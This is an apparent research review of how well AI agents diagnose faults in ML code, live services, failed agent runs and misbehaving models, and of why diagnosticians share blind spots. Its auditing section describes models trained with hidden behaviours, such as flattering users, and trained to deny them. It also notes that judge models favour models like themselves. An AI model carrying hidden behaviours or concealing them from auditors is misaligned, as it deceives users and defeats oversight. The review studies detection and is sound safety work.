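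There are also good reasons to think that a fault is harder to find when the program has others. When a program has only one fault, that fault accounts for the whole gap between the program's actual score and the score it would get without faults, and the gap usually remains until the agent fixes it. With ten faults, an agent can close the gap by fixing the worst of them and improving something else. After that, the score no longer shows that faults remain. Opus itself ended every ten-fault attempt before reaching the 80-turn limit, so a shortage of turns was not the problem.

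Wu and colleagues found that the best agents, including Opus and Sonnet 5.5, edited the code at nearly all of the planted faults. Many of the remaining faults must therefore be in places that the agent changed without fully repairing, so a lack of searching doesn't fully explain Opus's failures. A half-repaired line is probably harder for a reviewer to notice than an untouched one, because its place in the list of changes makes it look fixed.

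Grading errors can also lower the pass rate. If the judge wrongly rejects one sound repair in fifty, a perfect repair of ten faults passes only 82% of the time (0.98¹⁰). A human practitioner checked some of the ratings of how realistic the faults were, which is a different judgement from whether a repair is sound. Wu and colleagues also ran a larger trial on 190 programs, in which a reviewing model gave one verdict on each repair as a whole. Claude Opus 5 restored the score in 69% of runs with planted changes in about ten places, and dealt with the verified faults in 53%. Restored scores overstate repair in this trial too, but by much less than in the 22 programs.

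The simple calculation fails for the version with about 49 faults. If Opus had an independent 54.9% chance of fixing each fault, it would essentially never fix every fault in a program, yet it did so in two. Its successes must cluster, with every fault fixed in those two programs and roughly half fixed in the others. The average rate per fault is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will do on a particular system.

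### Faults that look normal

The type of fault matters as well as the number. An agent in BuggyMLE can see the validation score but not the test score, so it gets no sign of silent faults like the off-by-one error, which damage only the final answers. All ten models that Wu and colleagues examined fault by fault fixed a smaller share of silent faults than of faults that lower the validation score.

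Many silent faults are in the code that formats and writes the answers. Across the versions with one, five and ten faults, Sonnet 5 fixed 19% of the faults in that code, compared with about 43% of all faults. Opus 5.5, the newer model, fixed 76% of them, compared with about 82% of all faults, which narrowed the gap from about 24 percentage points to about 6.

Training can change this as well. Qwen3.5-9B, the small open model that spent 43 turns adjusting the wrong file, fixed 4% of the faults in the output code. After Wu and colleagues trained it on thousands of repairs of other programs, it fixed 83%, slightly more than Opus. It had probably learned where to look, since training didn't make a model of that size a better reasoner than Opus. If so, telling an agent to check everything that happens after the last visible measurement might bring part of the same benefit, though Wu and colleagues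 did not try this.

All ten models had their lowest success on the most realistic planted faults, those that Claude Opus 5 rated 4 or 5 on a scale from 1 (obvious sabotage) to 5 (a mistake a competent engineer could easily make). Sonnet 5, for example, completely removed the planted lines for 16% of these faults and for 27 to 28% of the less realistic ones. A human practitioner who looked at 30 of the planted faults judged 27 plausible in real code.

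In one fault with the top rating, every line of the program is valid, but the line that switches the model to training mode is in the wrong place. Some parts of a model behave differently in training and in testing, so the program has to switch them back to training mode after each check on the validation data. The faulty program, which recognises dog breeds, does this only once, at the start. After the first check, the model stays in testing mode, and some of its internal statistics stop updating for 44 of the 45 passes through the data.

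Another realistic fault is confusing the rank of each value with the order that sorts the values. A program that ranks 30, 10 and 20 from smallest to largest should write 3, 1, 2, because 30 is the third smallest, 10 the smallest and 20 the second smallest. The faulty program writes 2, 3, 1, which is the order in which to read the values to get them sorted. Both lists contain the numbers from 1 to 3, so the file looks fine. An engineer who only reads the code may well miss the mistake, though running it on three numbers would reveal it at once.

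Other realistic faults are choices that are reasonable on some data and harmful on other data. Wu and colleagues mention programs that discard too many negative examples, or that use an unsuitable amount of label smoothing, a setting that keeps a model from becoming too sure of its answers. An agent cannot tell from the code alone whether such a choice is wrong, so it has to change the setting and measure the result. A low success rate on these faults partly reflects how hard it is to say what the right diagnosis is.

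### Reading before running

An agent that works by trial and error can run many experiments and learn little from them. One test program, which looks for cacti in aerial photographs, had five planted faults. The untrained Qwen3.5-9B used all 80 of its turns, rewriting files and training extra models of its own, and fixed three faults. The trained version read the code first, listed four suspected faults, reversed all four in a single turn and ran the program. The validation score was no better than guessing, which led it to the fifth fault, and it finished after 14 turns.

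Across many programs, the trained model wrote far fewer throwaway scripts than the untrained one and opened more of the files that contained faults. Both models reran the program after their last edit in most attempts. The gain seems to have come from forming a better idea of where the faults could be before running anything, which Rasmussen called the knowledge-based part of diagnosis. Still, much of what the trained model learned may have been rules, since it had seen many planted faults by then.

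Reversing four changes at once is fine for getting the program working, but to explain the failure, the agent would still have to test each change separately.

### Large programs and code the model has never seen

The size of the required change seems to matter more to a model's success than the size of the codebase. Wu and colleagues compared the average success rates of AI models on eight public coding benchmarks. The size of the change, measured in files, separate places and lines, explained about 76% of the variation between benchmarks, while the size of the codebase explained about 5%. Eight benchmarks are very few for this kind of analysis, and some of their tasks, such as writing a program from scratch, are not debugging. But the result fits the scores on planted faults, where models did well when the repair was in one place.

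OpenAI's SRE-Bench comes closer to testing models on entirely unfamiliar code. It consists of 262 compiled programs, which contain processor instructions but not the source code a programmer would read. OpenAI made them from 19 privately developed programs so that no model could have seen the originals. The model has to work out what each compiled program does and meet six objectives. Given four attempts, GPT-6 Astra met all six for 99.2% of the programs, compared with 68.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

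This makes it hard to argue that current models can only handle code that resembles what they have read. Still, a diagnosis also requires knowing what the program was supposed to do. Counting a success in any of the four attempts also inflates the result somewhat, because someone who gets four different diagnoses of a real failure has to decide which one to believe.

### Planted, natural and published faults

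A planted fault is an imperfect substitute for a natural one. In BuggyMLE, the agent knows that something is wrong and what score a working program reaches, while the people who run a new AI-built system may know neither. Wu and colleagues also kept a planted change only if it made the program crash or clearly lowered its score. The loader fault in the invented company would not have qualified, because it did no harm until a large file arrived.

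Familiarity with similar programs can help a model find planted faults even when the code is new. Kaggle's users have published many solutions to the competitions that BuggyMLE uses, so a model can predict roughly what a normal solution looks like. In one program, a planted line raised every predicted probability to the power of 1.8 before writing it to the answer file. An agent can guess that this line is wrong simply because other programs don't have it. This skill is useful but would be less reliable in a system whose builder had good reasons for an unusual design. The test is also limited to faults that an AI agent can come up with, because an agent planted them.

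Natural faults avoid some of these problems, but if they are public, a model may have read the solution. *Aligning Autoresearch* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes SilentTrain Bench, ten tasks drawn from real silent bugs in training code. The bugs come from a published collection of silent errors and from the change histories of well-known libraries, such as PyTorch, and of smaller research projects. The agent succeeds if it writes a patch that restores the program's performance. It has up to 24 hours for each task but only four CPU cores, so the training runs have to be small.

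An AI agent using Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 also built this benchmark. Models attempted the tasks in each draft to measure its difficulty, but only after the agent's own reference solution had scored at least 0.9. This requirement guards against impossible problems like those that spoiled OpenAI-Proof Q&A. When the agent designed a benchmark of its own choosing without human direction, Claude Opus 5 scored 98 out of 100 on it. For SilentTrain Bench, people gave the agent detailed instructions and source material. The tasks became harder still in a version where people also gave advice between drafts.

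Some drafts were too easy partly because they included memorised bugs. In one draft, a reviewing model flagged two tasks about well-known mistakes as "likely memorized". In one of these tasks, a program did not reset its gradients, the numbers used to adjust the model, before each training step. Programmers have discussed this mistake online for years. Muse Spark's perfect score on the two tasks is therefore little evidence that it could diagnose a new fault by reasoning.

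The three debugging tests therefore have different weaknesses:

| Test | Where the faults come from | Whether a model may have seen them | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's debugging evaluation | Real bugs in the company's research | Unlikely from public sources, but outsiders can't check OpenAI's own data | The model finds and resolves the bug |
| BuggyMLE | An AI agent plants them | Not these faults, but probably similar healthy programs | The score recovers and every planted fault is gone |
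| SilentTrain Bench | Real bugs in public code | Yes, possibly with the published repair | Performance recovers |

SilentTrain Bench would accept a symptom fix that restored performance. This may matter less than in BuggyMLE's harder versions. For the tasks from small research projects, Li and colleagues chose code in which a single defect accounts for the loss of performance, and BuggyMLE's results suggest that a recovered score is fairly good evidence of a real repair when there is only one fault. A recovered score is not good evidence of a repair in a system with an unknown number of faults.

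Some evidence suggests that skill on planted faults carries over to natural ones. Wu and colleagues tested their trained version of Qwen3.5-9B on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 problems that users and developers had reported in real software projects. It solved 33.0% of them, up from 24.3% before the training. Both versions were equally likely to have seen the projects beforehand, so memory doesn't explain the improvement. But the mix of training tasks made a large difference. A version trained only on programs with one to five planted changes solved 17.0%, and one trained only on programs with thirty or more solved 22.0%, both below the original model.

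## How well AI systems diagnose live services, failed agents and misbehaving models

An agent that debugs a training program can usually open the code, change a line and run the program again. That is harder with a live service, because customers are using it and the conditions that caused the failure may be gone, so the agent has to reason mostly from what the system recorded. When an AI agent fails at a long task, the record is a transcript that can run to a hundred steps. A trained model that misbehaves has no readable code for its behaviour, but an investigator can still prompt it and study its answers.

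### From an incident report to the code

*DistDebug-Bench* contains 120 real bugs from 11 distributed systems. The agent gets an incident report and the code from before the fix, and has to identify the blocks of code that caused the failure. For each bug, three people independently used the eventual fix to identify the faulty blocks, then resolved their disagreements. Half of the blocks are about four lines or shorter, and nearly half of the bugs involve more than one block.

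The reports give the agent little information. Only 20 include logs, and 28 include a stack trace, which lists the functions that were running when a program crashed. In 82 reports, neither the title nor the description names the function at fault.

| Model | Right files found | Right blocks found | Share of named blocks that were right | Bugs with unstable diagnoses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 86.1% | 72.6% | 46.0% | 14 |
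| Claude Opus 5.5 | 84.5% | 71.8% | 49.0% | 19 |
| GPT-5.5 | 86.2% | 70.0% | 37.3% | 23 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 76.7% | 59.5% | 45.5% | 19 |
| o4-mini | 64.2% | 42.1% | 37.3% | 33 |

With 120 bugs, the 95% confidence interval for Astra's 72.6% runs from about 66% to 79%, so its lead over Opus is only weak evidence that it is better. Both models find the right file more often than the right lines, and both also flag a lot of code that didn't cause the bug.

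The wording of the report matters much more than the choice between these two models. Among reports with no usable stack trace, Astra finds 94.8% of the right blocks when the report names the faulty function and 65.6% when it names none of the code involved. The second group has 42 reports, and complaints from users who have never seen the code would probably look like them.

The last column of the table gives the number of bugs for which the share of right blocks found varied by more than 20 percentage points between three attempts. For one bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of machines, the result depended on how agents searched one machine's log, which contained an error message that revealed the cause. Agents that searched the log for "Exception" found the message. Others opened the log at particular line numbers, or searched for messages about how the machines elect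 a leader, and saw only unrelated errors.

Most of the low scores seem to be real failures of diagnosis. In a check of 20 diagnoses by GPT-5.4 that had found none of the right blocks, 16 were wrong or incomplete. The other four explained the failure correctly but blamed a different place in the code, and an engineer might well accept them. A bad diagnosis can also do harm. In a trial on six bugs, a repair agent edited the right block in 11% of attempts when it had no diagnosis, 50% when it had a good one and 0% when it had a poor one. Six bugs are too few to trust the exact figures, but a confident wrong answer could plausibly send the repair agent to the wrong place.

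Anyone who tests an agent on their own past incidents should also delete the code's later history from the folder, which was one of the benchmark's precautions. The bug's original issue number appeared in 102 of GPT-5.4's 360 attempts before that history was deleted, and in 4 afterwards.

### From measurements to the faulty component

During an outage, engineers often need to find the broken component before the faulty line of code. They use telemetry, which is the measurements, logs and records of calls between components that a running service produces. The OpenRCA benchmark tests whether models can find the causes of 335 failures in telecom, banking and online market systems by searching tens of gigabytes of telemetry. According to *DataTrace* (2026), even strong models solve well under half of the cases.

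Newer models do much better on a cleaner selection of such failures. *Free to Look, Free to Reason* (Bi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used 90 cases from eight public datasets, including OpenRCA and its successor. GPT-6.1 Sol, working through OpenAI's general-purpose coding tool Codex, ranked a true root cause first in 87.0% of them, and GPT-6 Astra did so in 86.7%. The best statistical method succeeded in 38.9%, and picking components at random would succeed in 5.5%.

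Agents designed specifically for this job did worse than general tools. On three cheaper models, five published agents with built-in procedures averaged between 16% and 53%, while three simple set-ups that let the model decide how to reason averaged between 65% and 77%. In one case that shows why, a faulty setting in an online shop meant that the inventory service's address no longer led to any running copy of the service, so the shopping-cart service's calls to it failed. The cart produced a burst of errors, while inventory produced none because it was no longer receiving requests.

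A statistical method that looks for rising numbers will miss the inventory failure, because its main symptom was a number that fell to zero. The cart's log did contain evidence of it: a line about refused connections to inventory appeared 43 times before the failure and 609 times during it. One of the published agents followed a procedure with no step for reading logs, and it blamed the cart. GPT-6 Luna, one of the cheaper models, diagnosed the case correctly with all three simple set-ups.

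The 87% overstates performance in practice for two reasons. First, Bi and colleagues kept only 348 of the 542 cases they screened. They dropped cases that had several faults, cases where they found no evidence of the fault in the telemetry, and cases where something was already wrong beforehand. These rules are sensible for a fair comparison, but a real outage may break any of them. Second, the agent only has to name a component, so "inventory" counts as correct whether or not the agent noticed the faulty setting.

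Fang, Yang and colleagues (2026) deliberately caused the failures in the 500 benchmark cases of *OpenRCA 2.0*, so they could trace step by step how each one spread. Averaged over 11 models, the agents named at least one faulty service in 76.0% of cases but identified the exact set of root causes in 20.7%. An agent fails the exact test if it misses one cause or adds a wrong one, so the low figure is consistent with the trouble models have with programs containing several planted faults.

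In 61.5% of cases, the agents also linked the service they named to the symptom by a path that Fang and colleagues could verify. About a fifth of the correct names therefore came without a correct explanation of what happened. The name alone may be enough for someone who only wants to know what to restart, but it doesn't show whether the agent diagnosed the failure or guessed.

### Two accounts from practice

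*Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 conference talk by Alex Palcuie of Anthropic's reliability team, describes using Claude to work on Claude's own failures. Palcuie began as a sceptic, and by January he was turning to Claude before his monitoring dashboards, but he says it cannot fix incidents.

Palcuie considers Claude superhuman at gathering evidence. On New Year's Eve, one of Anthropic's models began returning server errors, and he asked Claude to look. Claude found the faulty image-handling code within seconds, then noticed that each failing request it opened had exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts were sending such requests, and they belonged to a batch of roughly 4,000 created in the same way at about the same time. Claude concluded that this was fraud. Palcuie says he would have only filed a bug report about the images.

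Claude does worse when two things go wrong together and it has to work out which caused the other. Anthropic's servers keep a cache of intermediate results to avoid reprocessing the same text for every new word. If they lose the cache, they have to reprocess many prompts at once. On Palcuie's graphs, requests roughly double when errors appear. Each time, Claude concluded that demand had gone up and recommended more servers. He corrected it six or seven times. Adding a correction to Claude's standing instructions helps with this failure, he says, but Claude still confuses correlation with causation in others.

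The shop's failure was easier to diagnose in one respect, because a log line contained the name of the service that had refused the connection. Palcuie's graph doesn't show which way the causation runs. Someone who knows how the cache works can predict that losing it would increase the servers' work while the number of messages from users stayed the same, and then count the messages to check. This is what Rasmussen called knowledge-based reasoning. Claude was instead applying a rule that is usually right. *Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (2026), which tests open models on cloud failures, lists the same mistake as "spurious causal attribution". Palcuie's account is one engineer's experience with models that are now several releases old, and newer ones may do better.

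*How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) is a more favourable account from the team behind Kiro, Amazon's AI coding product. The company is describing its own product and picked the examples. In one, an alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning because a model's answers were stalling halfway. An agent running on Kiro posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later, with links to the queries behind each claim.

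The diagnosis was useful because it quickly narrowed the cause to either a bug or a problem with scaling capacity, but the engineer on duty still had to decide which to pursue. Claude kept getting a very similar choice wrong at Anthropic.

In another of Kiro's examples, an alarm suggested that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where that request had gone and found that 96.5% of the errors came from two of the isolated groups of servers. That pointed to uneven quotas, and checking them exposed a bug in another system. As Somarouthu says, an engineer could have done the same, but probably not in the middle of the night on a weekend.

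The Kiro agent has 107 written playbooks. It sees an index of them and opens one when a ticket matches, so the playbooks are available but don't determine how it investigates. Bi and colleagues suggest trying a similar arrangement next. The agent only reads data in 96.9% of its tool calls, which makes it fairly safe to leave running at night. It also means that the agent mostly checks explanations against existing records and rarely tests them by changing something.

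### Finding the step where an agent went wrong

Suppose someone asks a coding agent to fix a program that prints the wrong date. The bug is in the code that reads the date, but at step 9 the agent decides that the printing code is at fault. It spends the next 40 steps rewriting the wrong file, and the test fails at step 50. Someone who wants to improve the agent needs to know about the mistake at step 9, but the only visible sign is the failed test.

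In *TrajAudit* (Wang, Xie and Huo, 2026), the step to find in a failed run is the earliest decisive error. A step is decisive if some other action at that point, with everything before it unchanged, would have made the run succeed. The paper takes this definition from Who&When, a 2025 benchmark of 184 failed runs on general tasks such as web browsing.

Read literally, the definition is too broad. It would nearly always make step 1 decisive, however harmless that step was, because an agent that guessed the correct repair there would have succeeded. Wang and colleagues therefore told annotators to mark a step only when the agent had settled on a flawed direction, and to ignore wrong ideas it was merely exploring. This rule is reasonable, but it makes the right answer partly a matter of judgement. Two annotators working separately reached an agreement score of 0.78, where 1 is perfect agreement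 and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

They also checked 30 of the labels by experiment, replacing the marked step with a corrected one and letting the agent continue from there. All 30 runs succeeded. This is good evidence that the marked steps mattered, but weaker evidence that they were the earliest ones that did, because a helpful correction at a neighbouring step might also have rescued the run.

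Even the short runs in Who&When have been difficult for models to diagnose. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) gave several models the transcripts and simply asked them to identify the failing step. None did well, and larger models weren't reliably better. On the longer transcripts, commercial models were only modestly better than much smaller open ones.

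RootSE, a benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is harder. It contains 102 failed coding runs that average 52 steps, and about three quarters of their text is tool output, most of it irrelevant. The team's diagnostic system, TrajAudit, hides any output that contains neither a code change nor a word such as "error" or "exception". It makes a first guess from the failed test, and then a model investigates and can reopen any of the hidden output.

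With Claude Sonnet 4.5, TrajAudit named the exact step in 52.0% of runs and came within three steps in 65.7%. When given the entire transcript at once, the same model named the exact step in 24.5% of runs. TrajAudit's exact-step accuracy fell to 38.2% without hiding parts of the transcript and to 34.3% without the first guess. Early guesses keep many agents searching the wrong part of a program, but TrajAudit's first guess comes from the failed test and seems to do more good than harm.

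Finding the step and explaining it are somewhat different skills. Gemini 3.1 Pro found the exact step in 55.9% of runs, more often than Sonnet 4.5. But its explanation was right in only 45.9% of runs, compared with 52.9% for Sonnet. Newer models have since overtaken the ones Wang and colleagues tested, so these scores probably understate what is possible now. They kept only runs with exactly one failing test, because it is hard to tell which error was decisive when more than one test fails. This removed 262 of the 364 runs left after the earlier filters.

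TrajAudit reads a finished record without rerunning anything. *SIRCA* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also avoids reruns, but it starts from users' complaints, such as a remark that a figure is wrong. It traces the error back through the steps that passed it on. A model then proposes repairs and judges whether each would have prevented the complaint. On the two halves of Who&When, SIRCA found the right step 37% and 14% more often, in relative terms, than the best earlier method on each. Its weakness is that it never runs the proposed repairs. Judging an untested repair takes much the same skill as predicting what a fault would do, which models did poorly in Dan's experiments with simulated robots.

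Labels for this task are expensive, so some researchers use models to produce them. *ReCast* (2026) had three language models pick the root-cause step in 1,496 failed runs. All the valid answers agreed in 766 runs, and two out of three agreed in another 346. People decided the remaining 384. A high score on a benchmark labelled mostly by models partly measures how closely a system's answers match those models' answers.

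### Auditing a model for a planted flaw

A trained model's behaviour comes from billions of adjusted numbers, so when it misbehaves there may be no faulty line of code or wrong step to find. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) test whether an agent can at least identify the misbehaviour. They trained 56 versions of an open model, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or favouring a particular country. They also trained the models not to admit to the behaviour when asked.

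The investigating agent is not told which behaviour to look for, and neither is a model attempting the six auditing tasks in OpenAI's debugging evaluation. The agent can hold as many conversations with the suspect model as its budget allows, then makes ten guesses. It passes if any of them describes the planted behaviour.

The agent succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only hold ordinary conversations with the model under investigation. The most useful extra tool raised this to 58.0%. With this tool, a second model writes many varied openings of a text, and the model under investigation continues them outside the usual chat format, where it is more likely to reveal something it would otherwise hide. Letting the agent write such openings itself, one at a time, brought no improvement. Tools that examine the model's internal workings helped with some of the models tested but did less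 well overall, and one meant to make the model more honest lowered the success rate to 22.3%.

Several of these tools had looked good when the researchers tested them alone, but the agent sometimes didn't use them enough or couldn't tell a real clue from noise. Other times it had the clue but failed to form the right hypothesis.

The agent's success also depended heavily on how the flaw got into the model. Some models learned their behaviour from documents describing it, and with the best tool the agent found the behaviour in more than 80% of attempts. The best tool helped much less with models that learned from examples of the behaviour itself. A flaw that arises by accident in training could resemble either kind or neither, so 58% is not a reliable estimate of the chance of catching one.

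The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025, and a current one would probably do better. But allowing ten guesses is generous, because the reader has to find out which one is right. Every model in the set also has a planted behaviour, so the score doesn't measure how often the agent would wrongly report a problem in a healthy model.

An audit can also succeed without diagnosing the failure. The agent can report that a model flatters its users, for example, without finding the root cause in the model's training.

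Research on repair can also skip that question. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic reduce ten failures in small open models, including deception and a tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. People had already named each failure and found a way to measure it, so an agent could change the training, read the score and try again, the kind of work current models do very well.

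The comparison suggests that agents are better at removing a known misbehaviour than at discovering an unknown one, though the two experiments used different models and tasks. A lower score also doesn't prove that the cause was fixed, since a change to the training could suppress a behaviour only in the situations the test covers.

### Right answers, evidence and experiments

The percentages for these three kinds of system measure different things, so they can't show which kind is hardest to diagnose.

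| | Live services | Failed agent runs | Misbehaving models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What counts as right | The faulty component, or the blocks of code behind the failure | The earliest decisive step, as people or models labelled it | A description of the planted behaviour |
| How complete the evidence is | Partial, since the service may not have recorded the decisive event | Nearly complete for what the agent did, but long and full of noise | Open-ended, since the agent can always ask another question |
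| Whether the agent may experiment | Rarely in these tests, and only with care in a live service | Possible by resuming the run from a changed step, though TrajAudit and SIRCA only read | Yes, freely |

Freedom to experiment isn't enough for reliable diagnosis. The auditing agent could test the model it was auditing with any question, but it still failed in 42% of attempts with its best tool. It improved most when another model supplied a wide range of things to try, so its main difficulty seems to have been finding the right question.

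Experiments look useful for diagnosing failed agent runs, but current methods mostly don't use them. Wang and colleagues resumed runs from a corrected step to check their own labels, and a diagnostic system could test the most likely causes of a failure the same way. They put the cost of a coding run at nearly a dollar and consider repeated runs too expensive on a large scale. For a single failure that someone needs to understand, though, ten reruns would cost less than an hour of an engineer's time. Resuming a run requires a copy of the environment as it was at that step, and an agent that has sent emails or changed a live database can't safely repeat those actions.

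In a live service, the most practical experiment is often to roll back a recent change. Palcuie reports that Claude quickly lists what changed just before an incident, but is too ready to name one of the changes as the root cause. He advises undoing the change, if that is easy, and seeing whether the errors stop. This is a better test than rereading the logs, but it can also mislead, because a rollback usually restarts the servers, and a restart can clear a fault unrelated to the change. To check for this, the engineers could restart some of the servers without undoing the change and see whether those recover too.

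## Choosing a diagnostician that does not share the builder's blind spots

The success rates in the last two sections are averages over faults of many origins. A company with a failed system needs to know how often a diagnostician would miss the faults that its particular builder leaves. If the builder and diagnostician are the same model, or models trained on much the same text, the diagnostician may miss those faults considerably more often than a benchmark suggests.

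### Two kinds of overlap

A diagnostician overlaps with the builder if it tends to miss the kinds of fault the builder tends to make, and with another diagnostician if both tend to miss the same faults. A company that wants one diagnostician should worry about how much that diagnostician overlaps with the builder. Overlap between diagnosticians matters once the company considers paying for two.

An invented example shows how much overlap with the builder can matter. Suppose half of the builder's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it leaves a fault in 2% of the easy ones and 38% of the hard ones. Then 95% of its faults are in hard tasks (0.38 out of 0.40). A diagnostician with the same weakness might miss 2% of the faults in easy tasks and 38% of those in hard tasks. It would miss 20% of the faults in a benchmark where they are split equally between easy and hard tasks, but about 36% of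 this builder's faults (0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.38). A diagnostician with the opposite strengths, which misses 38% of the faults in easy tasks and 2% of those in hard tasks, would get the same benchmark score but miss only about 4% of this builder's faults.

Real overlaps are surely less clear-cut. Still, a general benchmark could not distinguish these two diagnosticians, so a company that has kept a record of the faults its own builder has made should test candidates on them.

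For two diagnosticians, the number to look at is the joint miss, the share of faults that neither of them finds. Call their miss rates m₁ and m₂, and let r be the correlation between their misses, which is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if the two always miss together. Then:

joint miss = m₁m₂ + r√(m₁(1 − m₁) × m₂(1 − m₂))

If two diagnosticians each miss 20% of faults, they both miss 4% of faults when the correlation between their misses is r = 0, 12% at r = 0.5, and 20% at r = 1, where the second diagnostician adds nothing.

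A weaker partner can also be worth having if its misses are unrelated to those of the first diagnostician. By the same formula, a second diagnostician that misses 60% of faults then brings the joint miss rate down to 12%, the same as a partner that misses 20% but has an r of 0.5. If the weaker partner has an r of 0.3, the joint miss rate is about 18%, hardly better than one diagnostician alone.

This arithmetic counts a fault as found if either diagnostician reports it. Someone still has to tell the right diagnosis from the wrong ones, and two diagnosticians will produce more wrong diagnoses than one would.

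### Why separate attempts fail together

Two diagnosticians usually have a nonzero r even if they never communicate. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) shows why. It studies N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and the system uses the majority result. Proponents hoped that the teams' programs would rarely fail on the same input.

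Eckhardt and Lee defined an input's difficulty as the share of all possible programmers whose program would fail on it. If that share is 0.38, two programs chosen at random both fail on that input with probability 0.38². Averaged over all inputs, the probability that both fail is the square of the average difficulty plus the variance of the difficulty. Separately written programs therefore fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

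Two diagnosticians' misses can also be correlated just because both find the same faults hard. Suppose half of all faults are hard, each diagnostician misses an easy fault with probability 0.02 and a hard one with probability 0.38, and their misses are otherwise independent. Each misses 20% of faults on average, but both miss the same fault with probability (0.02² + 0.38²)/2, or about 0.072, rather than the 0.04 expected if their misses were fully independent. The correlation between their misses, r, is about 0.2.

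Assuming that programs fail independently can lead to large errors. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's illustrations, five versions of a program would bring the chance of failure below one in a billion if they failed independently, but seventeen are actually needed. They also showed that on inputs where more than half of programmers fail, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. A company that asks five models for a diagnosis and takes a vote may discard the answer of the one model that found an unusual fault, so it would do better to test the answer that differs from the rest.

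Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, checked whether this happens in practice. They had 27 students at two American universities each write a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students worked separately, using the same requirements document, and each program had to pass 200 test cases to be accepted. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases.

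Individually, the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases, about ten times the 126 or so expected if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together on two of those cases. About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved more than one program.

One shared fault was a mistake in geometry. A program can check whether three points lie on a line by measuring the angle they form, which is 0 or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. As a result, one program failed 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed whenever the second did. The students' university didn't seem to matter, since in a preliminary analysis all the common faults appeared at both universities. The experiment used one small problem and student programmers,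 so the factor of ten may not apply to other software.

In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents. They collected 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages, written by agents from several companies. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if they failed independently. Programs shared failures across languages and across agents. The excess was smaller than among the students' programs, but this doesn't prove that the agents were more varied, because the excess also depends on how often individual programs fail.

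The two teams disagree about what caused the shared faults. Ron and colleagues traced many of them to hard or ambiguous parts of the requirements. Knight and Leveson, who had rewritten the same document after an earlier trial exposed problems in it, blamed gaps in their students' understanding of geometry and computer arithmetic. Clearer requirements should help both builder and diagnostician if ambiguity is to blame, but not if some problems are simply hard.

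Ron and colleagues found that voting still helped. They formed every possible trio from the 48 programs, and taking each trio's majority result cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. If the programs had failed independently, the average would have fallen below one per million.

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, showed that joint failures become rarer if the teams must also use different methods, and that in theory they can be rarer than if the teams failed independently. Suppose one method of diagnosis misses 2% of one half of the faults and 38% of the other half, and a second method has the opposite pattern. Together they miss 0.02 × 0.38 of the faults in each half, or less than 1%, while two attempts with the same method would miss about 7% overall. Real methods may not complement each other so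 neatly. A later review, *Modelling software design diversity* by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, concludes that varied designs clearly improve reliability but that there is no agreement on how much.

### How alike the mistakes of language models are

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models, mostly to multiple-choice exam questions. On Helm, a leaderboard run by Stanford, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. On a second leaderboard, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time, compared with 13% at random.

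These percentages are not values of r, because they describe only the cases where both models are wrong, not how often that happens. They matter for a different decision, which is how far to trust two diagnosticians that name the same cause. Suppose each is right 70% of the time, their errors are unrelated, and when both are wrong they name the same wrong cause a third of the time. Then a diagnosis they agree on is right 94% of the time. If they instead name the same wrong cause in 60% of the cases where both are wrong, and their errors have an r of 0.5, the figure falls to 84%, which is still better than the 70% for one diagnostician alone.

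Using a model from a different company helped only a little in this data. Kim and colleagues estimate that two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often on Helm than models from different companies with similar accuracy, and about 7 points more often on the other leaderboard. More accurate models made more similar errors, even across companies. Models from different companies may also be the same underlying model. One model from Google and one from a company called Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between them.

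Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, also found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, in a study of 130 models. Their measure corrects for chance agreement, because two models that are each right 90% of the time will agree on at least 81% of questions even if their errors are unrelated.

A stronger pair of diagnosticians could therefore have fewer misses but a higher r, and may still have a lower joint miss rate. Two that each miss 20% of faults with an r of 0.2 will both miss about 7% of faults, while two that each miss 10% with an r of 0.6 will both miss about 6%. That gain is far smaller than a buyer would expect from the better individual scores.

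Goel and colleagues also had models grade other models' written answers without an answer key. The graders gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B judged Qwen2.5-7B right 71% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 67%. On the multiple-choice version of the questions, scored against known answers, Qwen2.5-7B got 41% and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

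A company risks this sort of favouritism when it picks a diagnostician close to its builder. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) measured it in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, using 37 open models on nine sets of problems, from sudoku to science questions. One model solved a problem and another judged whether the answer was right. The more similar the two models' solutions were, the more often the judge accepted wrong answers.

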